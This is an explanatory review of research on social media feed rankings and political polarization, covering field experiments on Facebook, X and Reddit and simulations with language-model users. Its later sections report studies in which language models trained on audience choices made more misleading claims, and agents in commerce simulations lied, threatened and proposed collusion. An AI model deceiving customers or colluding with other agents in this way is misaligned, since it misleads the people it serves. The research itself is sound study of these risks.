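In January 2025 Meta reversed course and said it would recommend more political content based on personal signals, according to Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025). Under its current policy, *Our Approach to Political Content* (September 2025), Meta treats political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts a user does not follow. Users can choose to see less politics. *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) describes a feature, available since October 2026, that lets users tell Facebook in ordinary language what they want more or less of. The policy gives no weights for comments and shares, so a party's social media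 team cannot look up whether attacks still get a ranking bonus, though it can test this by posting some.

In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow public posts. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* gives reach figures for the most-viewed posts in the United States, but in early 2026 these posts made up only a small fraction of all views. During Brazil's presidential election that autumn, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts, and Meta blamed technical errors. Wallace (2026) recounts in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that the electoral court gave the company 24 hours to prove it had not restricted either candidate. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced more restrictions than his opponent's.

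## Experiments that change what people see in their feeds

Experiments avoid the main weakness of before-and-after studies such as those of Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Researchers randomly divide consenting users into two groups and change the feeds of only one group. If the groups' attitudes later differ by more than chance would explain, the change to the feed caused the difference. Several teams have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit since 2020. Chronological feeds, and feeds with fewer posts from like-minded people, had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Feeds with less hostility or more reliable news had small effects. None of these experiments could measure what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed at once.

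### How researchers measure affective polarization

Researchers usually measure the gap between a person's feelings towards the two parties with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Among the American social media users surveyed for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the average gap was about 40 degrees, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 35 degrees. Researchers often report results in standard deviations to compare questions with different scales. In this sample, 0.1 standard deviations of the gap is 3.5 degrees.

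Other questions measure social distance, meaning how close a relationship people would accept with a supporter of the other party. Stray and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were, from 1 to 7, having friends from each party. To combine the two kinds of question, they expressed every answer as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose a Democrat is 1 standard deviation warmer than average towards Democrats and 1 colder than average towards Republicans. Her thermometer score is the average of the two, or 1. If her friendship score is 0.5, her index score is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75.

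The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party can narrow because they like the other party more or their own party less. Some studies measure only feelings towards the other party, so they cannot show how the gap changed. Thermometer ratings also don't show how people will behave. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization weakens support for democratic norms.

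The American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so researchers often describe an effect of 1.8 degrees as "three years" of polarization. The comparison conveys the size of the effect, but a survey answer that changes in a week may change back just as quickly.

### The 2020 studies with Meta

During the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook let outside academics experiment on consenting users. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and the company could not block publication. But Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods. Courthouse News reported that Meta also funded the study of chronological feeds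 and supplied 12 of the study's co-authors.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to test the idea of the echo chamber, in which people grow more extreme because they hear mostly from those who agree with them. They first examined what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got about half of their content from friends, pages and groups on the same political side, and 15 per cent from the other side. Only a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side.

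From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers then lowered the rank of everything from like-minded sources, including non-political posts, for about half of 23,377 users. The share of views from these sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent, or from about 143 views a day to 92. The share from sources on the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, because much of the space went to sources with no clear leaning. Users also partly offset the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

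None of the eight main attitudes changed measurably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. That is a loose limit, about 4 degrees on the thermometer if their users varied as much as those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. For affective polarization, however, they could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations among their participants, which is less than 1 degree. So this change to the feed probably had very little effect on how participants felt about the parties.

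The researchers offer several explanations. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, and people also hear about politics from television and friends. Opinions may be especially hard to shift during a heated campaign. For ethical reasons, the team only reduced like-minded content, although adding more might have had a larger effect on polarization.

The experiment also removed little hostility. Posts that Facebook's software classed as uncivil fell from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of views, or about one fewer a day. If insults polarize people more than agreement does, the experiment left most of the cause in place.

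Two companion studies changed other parts of the feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. According to IDDP's summary (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The other study cut the number of reshared posts. The 2018 ranking had rewarded resharing heavily. Neither change detectably affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

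Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization. That conclusion is fair for these three changes over three months, but not for every possible change.

### The emergency measures of November 2020

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's own ranking, but Facebook changed that ranking while the experiment was running. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that in the days after the election, employees showed Mark Zuckerberg that election misinformation was going viral and proposed an emergency change to the feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 "break-glass" changes during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues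 did not report.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news from more than a thousand outlets. After election day, the untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24 per cent and stayed lower until early March. This drop matters because Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which could easily lead readers to conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

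A rough calculation suggests that about half of that advantage could be temporary. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources. The algorithmic feed would then contain about 59. If the emergency measures had reduced that number by 24 per cent, it would have been about 78 without them. The everyday ranking would therefore have shown about 22 fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, rather than 41. The true figure could differ considerably, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the first 40 days of the experiment came before the election. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

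In the original paper, the researchers acknowledged that their results might have been different if they had tested some other ranking against Facebook's. This sensible caveat concerns the alternative feed. Bagchi and colleagues object instead that Facebook's own ranking, the standard of comparison, changed midway through the experiment.

The objection weakens the polarization result less. Users were randomly assigned to a feed, and both groups were studied over the same weeks, so the comparison is fair. However, it compares a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. If the everyday ranking is more polarizing than the emergency version was, the experiment would not have detected the difference. The echo-chamber study has a milder form of this problem, since both its groups used the algorithmic feed and the emergency measures presumably affected both.

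Bagchi and colleagues also point out that academics must register their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows what researchers are measuring could improve its feed during the study. They present this as a possibility and do not show that Facebook did it. The misinformation itself gave employees an obvious reason to propose the emergency change.

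### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. They paid each person a few dollars to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85 per cent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

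The study consisted of two experiments. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched the algorithm on. About 3,760 had been using the algorithm, and roughly half of them switched it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group that switched and the similar group that did not.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
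|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The changes in the first column are unlikely to be due to chance, while none of those in the second is distinguishable from zero. The group that switched off was about three times as large, so having too few participants doesn't explain the lack of detectable effects. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations in either direction.

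Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts in each of the two feeds from several hundred participants. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from political activists than the other feed (27 per cent against 22) and far fewer from news organisations (11 against 27). The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and the share of liberal posts only from 32 to 33.

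Suppose a user with a chronological feed switches the algorithm on and sees a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows him. If she later switches the algorithm off, his posts will still appear, because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone she follows. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may have followed dozens of accounts this way, so switching it off removes only part of its influence.

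The data fit this account. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had not. But only a small subset of participants supplied their feeds. People who choose the chronological feed are also, on average, older, better educated and more interested in hard news than other users. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could make such people respond differently to the same posts.

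The opinion changes came mostly from Republicans and independents. It is unclear why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promotes whatever gets attention, which happened to be conservative posts in that place and year. The posts it chose did have nearly five times as many likes on average. Gauthier and colleagues mention the owner's preferences as another influence, although an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company.

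The 2020 studies also tested people who had used an algorithm for years, so they could have missed a lasting influence on opinions for the same reason. But this does not show that the ranking polarizes people's feelings, which did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on. Leaving a platform may have more effect, since it also removes posts from the accounts a person follows. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized.

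### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel each other out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features. These included animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile.

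The study ran in July and August 2024. After three days with a normal feed, participants spent seven days in one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, which 727 people completed, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the second, which 529 completed, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics.

In the first experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (margin of error 0.15 to 4.06). In the second, people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Short surveys inside the feed also found less anger and sadness in the first experiment and more in the second, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving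 the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Participants normally saw about 158 posts a day, of which around 17 were hostile. The first experiment removed over 90 per cent of the hostile posts, or about 15 a day, whereas the echo-chamber study removed about one uncivil post a day. The studies defined "hostile" and "uncivil" differently, but the difference in the number of posts removed may be the main reason only one study found an effect.

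The second experiment raised the number of hostile posts by only about 4 a day, yet had as large an effect as removing 15. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding divisive material has a larger effect than removing it. But the margins of error are so wide that the true effects could be quite different in size.

Piccardi and colleagues describe the effects as equivalent to about three years of rising polarization. They measured feelings the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. They also asked only how participants felt about the other party. If people who saw fewer attacks also felt warmer towards their own party, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties would have narrowed by less than 2.11 degrees or stayed the same. The participants were American partisans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics.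 Two thirds were Democrats.

Political posts got more likes and reshares than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A program that maximises engagement might therefore show people more political posts, including more hostile ones, without favouring the hostile ones. This was an exploratory finding on one platform, and Facebook's earlier ranking gave much more weight to comments.

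### Five new rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for longer and covered more platforms. Its organisers chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The organisers randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one of the five rankings or, as a control, to the platforms' usual order. The table gives the results in standard deviations and marks those significant at the 5 per cent level with an asterisk.

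| Ranking | What it did | Polarization index | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed, for example, compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* |
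| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Together the rankings reduced the polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations, which was statistically significant under the method the team had announced in advance. The thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 degrees, but that result on its own is significant only at the 10 per cent level. All five estimates point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. The differences between the rankings are too small compared with their margins of error to tell yet which ranking works best.

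Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party, while the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about half of the change in the index seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party. If the same was true of the thermometer ratings, people warmed to the other party by less than 1 degree. The new rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news, but they slightly increased general trust in other people.

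The rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (from an average of about 5.5) and 0.20 on Reddit (from about 1.8), but increased it by 0.32 on X (from about 3). The increase suggests that X's own ranking does not hold people's attention as well as it could. In 2020 Zuckerberg had refused any fix that would materially reduce interactions, but the losses on Facebook and Reddit are small. However, participants also reported slightly worse experiences, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content they considered bad for the world. Most of that decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so one of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarization also made people like their feeds less.

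Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, so comparing them is probably sound, but people who stay in such a study for months may not be typical. About 62 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, although the effect on polarization did not differ detectably between Democrats and others. The extension also worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

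When the researchers left out everyone who had used X at the start, the effect on the index shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The benefit may therefore have come mostly through X, which would fit the null results from Facebook. But the estimate from the smaller sample is less precise, so it doesn't rule out the full effect for people who don't use X.

### Why a platform-wide change could have a different effect

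All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals. In autumn 2020, 231 million Americans used Facebook every month, and Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of fewer than 12,000 of them, or about one in 20,000. No party or publisher would have noticed a difference in how often its posts were shared, so none had a reason to change what it posted, and the participants' friends went on sharing what they always had. The treatment and control groups therefore drew on the same supply of posts, and the experiment measured only the effect of showing some people a different selection from it.

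Let *G*(own, others) be the gap between a user's feelings towards the two parties, depending on her own ranking and everyone else's.

Measured effect = *G*(new, old) − *G*(old, old)

System-wide effect = *G*(new, new) − *G*(old, old)

The difference between the two is *G*(new, new) − *G*(new, old), the effect on her of everyone else also getting the new ranking. Suppose her gap is 40 degrees at first and 38.5 when she alone gets the new ranking, so the measured effect is −1.5. If everyone gets it, her gap might fall to 34 because parties attack each other less, a drop four times as large as the measured one. It might also rise to 41 because parties find a form of attack that the new ranking doesn't detect. The experiment would measure −1.5 in both cases.

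The same reasoning applies when an experiment finds no effect. If Facebook's ranking has made every party in a country nastier, voters with a chronological feed see the nastier parties too, as do voters who read about them in a newspaper or have never used Facebook. All of them may become more polarized, and the experiment will find no difference between the groups.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did. They argue that less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and that politicians and journalists would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts. They also suggest that their study captured the long-run effect, since users typically take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. It may have done so for users, but not for politicians and journalists, who had no platform-wide change to adapt to.

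There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Once a ranking demotes posts containing certain words, people who profit from hostility will look for other words, and a language model that catches most insults today may miss new ones next year. Parties already attacking each other may continue, as in the earlier two-party example. Users who find the new feed dull may move to a rival platform, an effect that would be too small to matter in an experiment on a few thousand people.

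Some conclusions from these experiments do not depend on how everyone else would react. With the posts available in 2020, reordering them by date or source for three months had little effect on how American Facebook users felt about the parties. Seeing hostile posts can make a person feel colder towards the other side, at least for a few days. X's algorithm changed some people's opinions and which accounts they followed.

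These experiments cannot support the claim that feed ranking plays no part in a country's polarization, or that a better ranking would undo three years of it. The Polish and Spanish parties complained that the ranking had led them to change their own posts, and the experiments leave out that part of its effect.

### Testing a ranking on whole regions

To measure how politicians and editors adapt to a feed's ranking, a platform would have to change the ranking for nearly everyone in some randomly chosen regions and leave it unchanged in the rest. Regions with their own elections and local press would be best, because their politicians and editors would have a reason to adapt. The experiment should last at least one election campaign. Researchers would survey voters and record what parties and publishers post.

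A more elaborate version would give the new ranking to nobody in some regions, half the users in others and everyone in the rest. In the half-treated regions, the difference between users with the new and old rankings shows the effect of a person's own feed. Researchers can also compare users there who keep the old ranking with users in untreated regions, and any difference must come from the changed behavior of others.

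Such an experiment needs many regions, because the number of regions matters more than the number of users. Suppose the average gap varies between regions by 3 degrees for unrelated reasons. With 10 treated regions and 10 untreated ones, chance alone would often produce a difference of more than 1.3 degrees, so an effect of 1.5 degrees would be hard to recognise. Researchers would need about 125 regions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if they also measured each region beforehand, or if the system-wide effect were larger.

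National politics would make the effect harder to measure, since a party leader's posts reach both treated and untreated regions. A platform also cannot easily get consent from a whole region, and a change that might affect an election calls for public oversight. The platform would have to disclose any other changes it made to its ranking during the experiment, which Facebook did not fully do in 2020. Simulated platforms avoid most of these difficulties, but their users are not real voters.

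Platforms already introduce changes in some countries before others, as Facebook did in Ethiopia and Myanmar. Facebook chose those countries because it was worried about them, so comparing them with the rest would not be fair, and a handful of countries would be too few for a precise estimate anyway. If a platform randomized the order of a regional rollout, it could learn much more from a change it was already going to make.

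## Simulations and laboratory studies in which everyone adapts

Researchers cannot change the feeds of a whole country, but they can build a small platform and change it for everyone on it. In most recent versions, a language model simulates the users. The researcher gives the model a persona, a short description of a person such as a retired Republican teacher who likes fishing. The researcher then shows it some posts and asks what that person would do next. A program records the answer, updates the feeds and moves on to the next user. A simulated audience is simpler, because the personas only read messages and choose between them.

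Field experiments on real feeds give a few people a new ranking while everyone else carries on as before. On a simulated platform, everyone can get the new ranking at once, and what one user shares changes what others see and whom they follow. The simulation can therefore estimate a system-wide effect, at least for its artificial users. The researchers' design determines how much of a real platform's adaptation it captures. None of the main studies lets readers, rankings and publishers all adapt together.

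### An artificial network with very little ranking

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) based 500 simulated users on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. A language model expanded each respondent's details into a biography, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the users. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly selected user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow somebody.

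Three familiar features of polarized platforms appeared. About 92 per cent of follows connected users on the same political side. A tenth of the users had at least three quarters of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90 per cent of the reposts. Users with stronger partisan views also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was practically zero.

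Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these problems may come from the way social networks grow, with or without a ranking algorithm. A user discovers new accounts when people she follows repost their posts. She follows the accounts she likes, and her feed then contains more posts like the ones she already sees.

The basic platform had a simple recommendation algorithm, although the researchers describe it as having none. Each feed contained five posts from accounts the user followed and five from strangers, and the program favoured strangers' posts that had many reposts. One of the six changes the researchers tried was to show strangers' posts by date, and that version is a cleaner test of a platform without a recommendation algorithm.

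| Change | Result compared with the basic platform |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts by date | Attention much less concentrated (the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203); no less political sorting; a stronger link between extreme views and influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention somewhat less concentrated (132 followers for the most-followed user); no measurable change in sorting or in the influence of extreme users |
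| Favour posts from the other political side | Little effect on anything |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Same-side follows down from about 92 to 87 per cent; a much weaker link between extreme views and influence; attention slightly more concentrated |
| Hide repost and follower counts | Network almost unchanged; users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | Network almost unchanged |

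In this simulation, the ranking explains much of the concentration of attention, but the political sorting persisted without it. Larooij and Törnberg guess that extreme posts had more influence in the date-ordered feed because they stood out more against a neutral background.

This is a good reason not to blame ranking algorithms for every echo chamber, but the platforms may still be responsible, since they also decide whether to have a repost button and what it does. The simulation also has no bearing on the complaints of the Polish and Spanish parties, because it includes no party or publisher that studies what spreads and changes its posts accordingly.

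Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as upper limits because they made their changes more drastic than a company would accept. But the four ranking changes affected only the five posts from strangers, so changing the whole feed might have a larger effect.

### Real readers and a ranking that responds to them

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) used an artificial ranking with real people. They adapted the model by Germano and colleagues, in which shares earn an article extra points. American participants saw ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum. Each participant clicked on one, read some of it and said whether they would like it or share it.

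In the first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9 per cent more likely. People preferred articles that matched their own politics. After clicking, about half of those on the far left and 47 per cent of those on the far right would have liked or shared the article, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else.

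In the second experiment, the choices of 1,534 people changed the order that later participants saw. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everybody. The other added 100 points for a like or share and kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers.

Suppose 100 far-left readers click on a far-left article and 100 moderate-left readers click on a moderate-left one. If only clicks count, each article gets 100 points. If 50 of the far-left readers and 35 of the moderate-left readers also like or share their article, the bonus raises the far-left article to 5,100 points and the moderate-left one to 3,600. The far-left article moves up the list, where moderate readers who arrive later are more likely to click on it.

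The results fit this account. With the bonus and separate lists, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15 to 20 per cent less often on centrist news. Far-right articles averaged position 7.7 in the shared list but 3.2 in the list for right-leaning readers. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly.

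Because people were randomly assigned to rankings, this is good evidence that such a ranking can change what people read. The result is less precise than one would expect from the number of participants, because each person's list depended on earlier participants' choices. There were only three independent lists for each combination of ranking and topic, too few for a firm conclusion about any one topic. Still, the articles people clicked on were more extreme on average for all four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

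The experiment tested the bonus and the separate lists only together. D'Ignazi and colleagues used simulations to separate their effects, and found that the separate lists did more than the bonus to drive the two sides' reading apart. This is unsurprising, since a list based only on right-leaning readers' choices will tend to favour right-leaning articles. Both settings were extreme, and the researchers measured clicks, which may change even if people's feelings about the parties do not.

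The ten articles on each topic stayed the same throughout, but a real publisher whose centrist reports kept moving down the list would have had a reason to write something else.

### Training a writer on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when the model writing the text adapts. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. El and Zou trained two small, freely downloadable language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

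For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 personas, each of which chose a message. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority chose, so that it would write more like that one. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the personas' comments on both messages. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then looked for problems in messages written for 1,024 new items per task. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback, and the relative change.

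| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 (+40%) | 2.28 → 2.60 (+14%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 (+12%) | 23.02 → 24.97 (+8%) |
| "Disinformation" in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 (+27%) | 5.08 → 6.41 (+26%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 (+16%) | 0.98 → 1.37 (+40%) |
| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 (+189%) | 7.78 → 5.53 (−29%) |

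Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the rises are small in absolute terms. The most striking, Qwen's 189 per cent, was an increase from 17 posts with disinformation to about 49, out of 1,024. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, while the personas barely preferred its new pitches to its old ones. Llama's posts with disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, even though the personas liked its posts better after training.

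"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o looked only for numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. One trained model's report of 80 deaths in a bombing counted because the article said at least 78, but an invented quotation without a number would not have. The check for misleading sales claims comes closer to ordinary deception. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

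The personas were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misleading sales claims and populist language again increased, by 18 and 19 per cent on average. Some of the harm depended on the audience, however, since disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average this time and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

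El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, which is close to the result with simulated customers. This supports the claim that the training made the sales pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that people preferred the deceptive ones. El and Zou did not repeat the test for Qwen, campaign statements or social media posts.

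El and Zou compare trained models only with untrained ones. A third group, trained on messages picked at random, would have shown how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind. The audience also never learned from experience. A real customer who receives a plastic watch case can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

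Some companies can interrupt this process on their own. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards blocked the job, though they allowed the sales and social media tasks. OpenAI could presumably restrict those too, but it cannot stop a campaign from training a downloaded model.

### Deception in stronger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with stronger models. In the closest study, *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts on behalf of firms with private weaknesses. After a session, each model reviewed it and rewrote its instructions. In the version that permitted deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 56 per cent of contracts after this revision, up from 12 per cent, and told more lies per session.

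But even before any revision, and without permission to deceive, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round bids. Competition therefore did not introduce their lies, though it may have made them more effective. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals cannot displace, but a single round of revision is too short to establish that.

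*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) also found deception by models that had no special training. The study examined 2,583 emails between 13 leading models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. About 12.6 per cent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude, with false claims the most common. The models' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade such conduct. The odds of a dishonest or threatening reply were 1.65 times as high after an email of the same kind, so bad behavior may spread between competitors. More successful models were no more prone to such behavior than weaker ones.

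Training under pressure doesn't always increase deception either. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) rewarded models for either business results or honesty. After 50 steps of trial-and-error training, the deception rate had risen or fallen by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance. Longer training might have had a clearer effect.

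*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a marketplace could make deception unprofitable. Simulated merchants competing for sales invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, despite an instruction to be honest. The marketplace could not check the claims and saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's rating for complaints above the rate an honest seller would receive by accident, about 7.5 per cent in this simulation. The penalty was harsher for highly rated sellers, because customers check their claims less carefully.

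The merchants made up far fewer claims once doing so lost them sales. They had some help, because after each fall in a seller's rating the researchers added a note prompting the model to reconsider its behavior. Still, the result suggests that a marketplace operator can change the rewards for deception without knowing which claims are true.

### How repeated rewriting loses facts

Information can also deteriorate when nobody is competing. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, the model used the new text to answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers were lost each time, so an editor who compared each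 version with the previous one might not notice the decline.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also lose facts. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word article through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each instructed to pass on the important parts. Only about 9 of 26 details survived, and most of the losses occurred in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. Some of this loss was expected, because the copies were told to pass on only what was important. In the accompanying experiments, human readers found text that had passed through such chains more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. Readers may therefore not complain about the loss, and a publisher that relies on their approval would have little reason to correct it.

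### What simulated people can and cannot show

Rates of deception differ widely between these studies. El and Zou found misleading claims in about 1 per cent of Qwen's sales pitches, while Yang and colleagues' merchants invented features in more than 60 per cent of their listings. Much of that difference must come from the studies' designs. Yang and colleagues hid some of a product's real features from the merchant, showed it rivals' listings and counted every claimed feature that the product lacked. El and Zou asked whether a pitch was likely to break consumer protection rules. Neither figure predicts how often a language model would deceive customers in a real shop. Comparisons within one study are more informative, because the definition and the task stay the same.

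Small technical choices also matter. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) examines how the feed, the size of the model, its prompt and the number of actions it may take affect engagement. Many earlier simulations allowed each user only one action at a time, whereas people often do several things in a burst. Researchers who find that changing the feed has an effect should check that the effect holds under other reasonable settings. Larooij and Törnberg did part of this by repeating their basic simulation with two other models, and found similar patterns.

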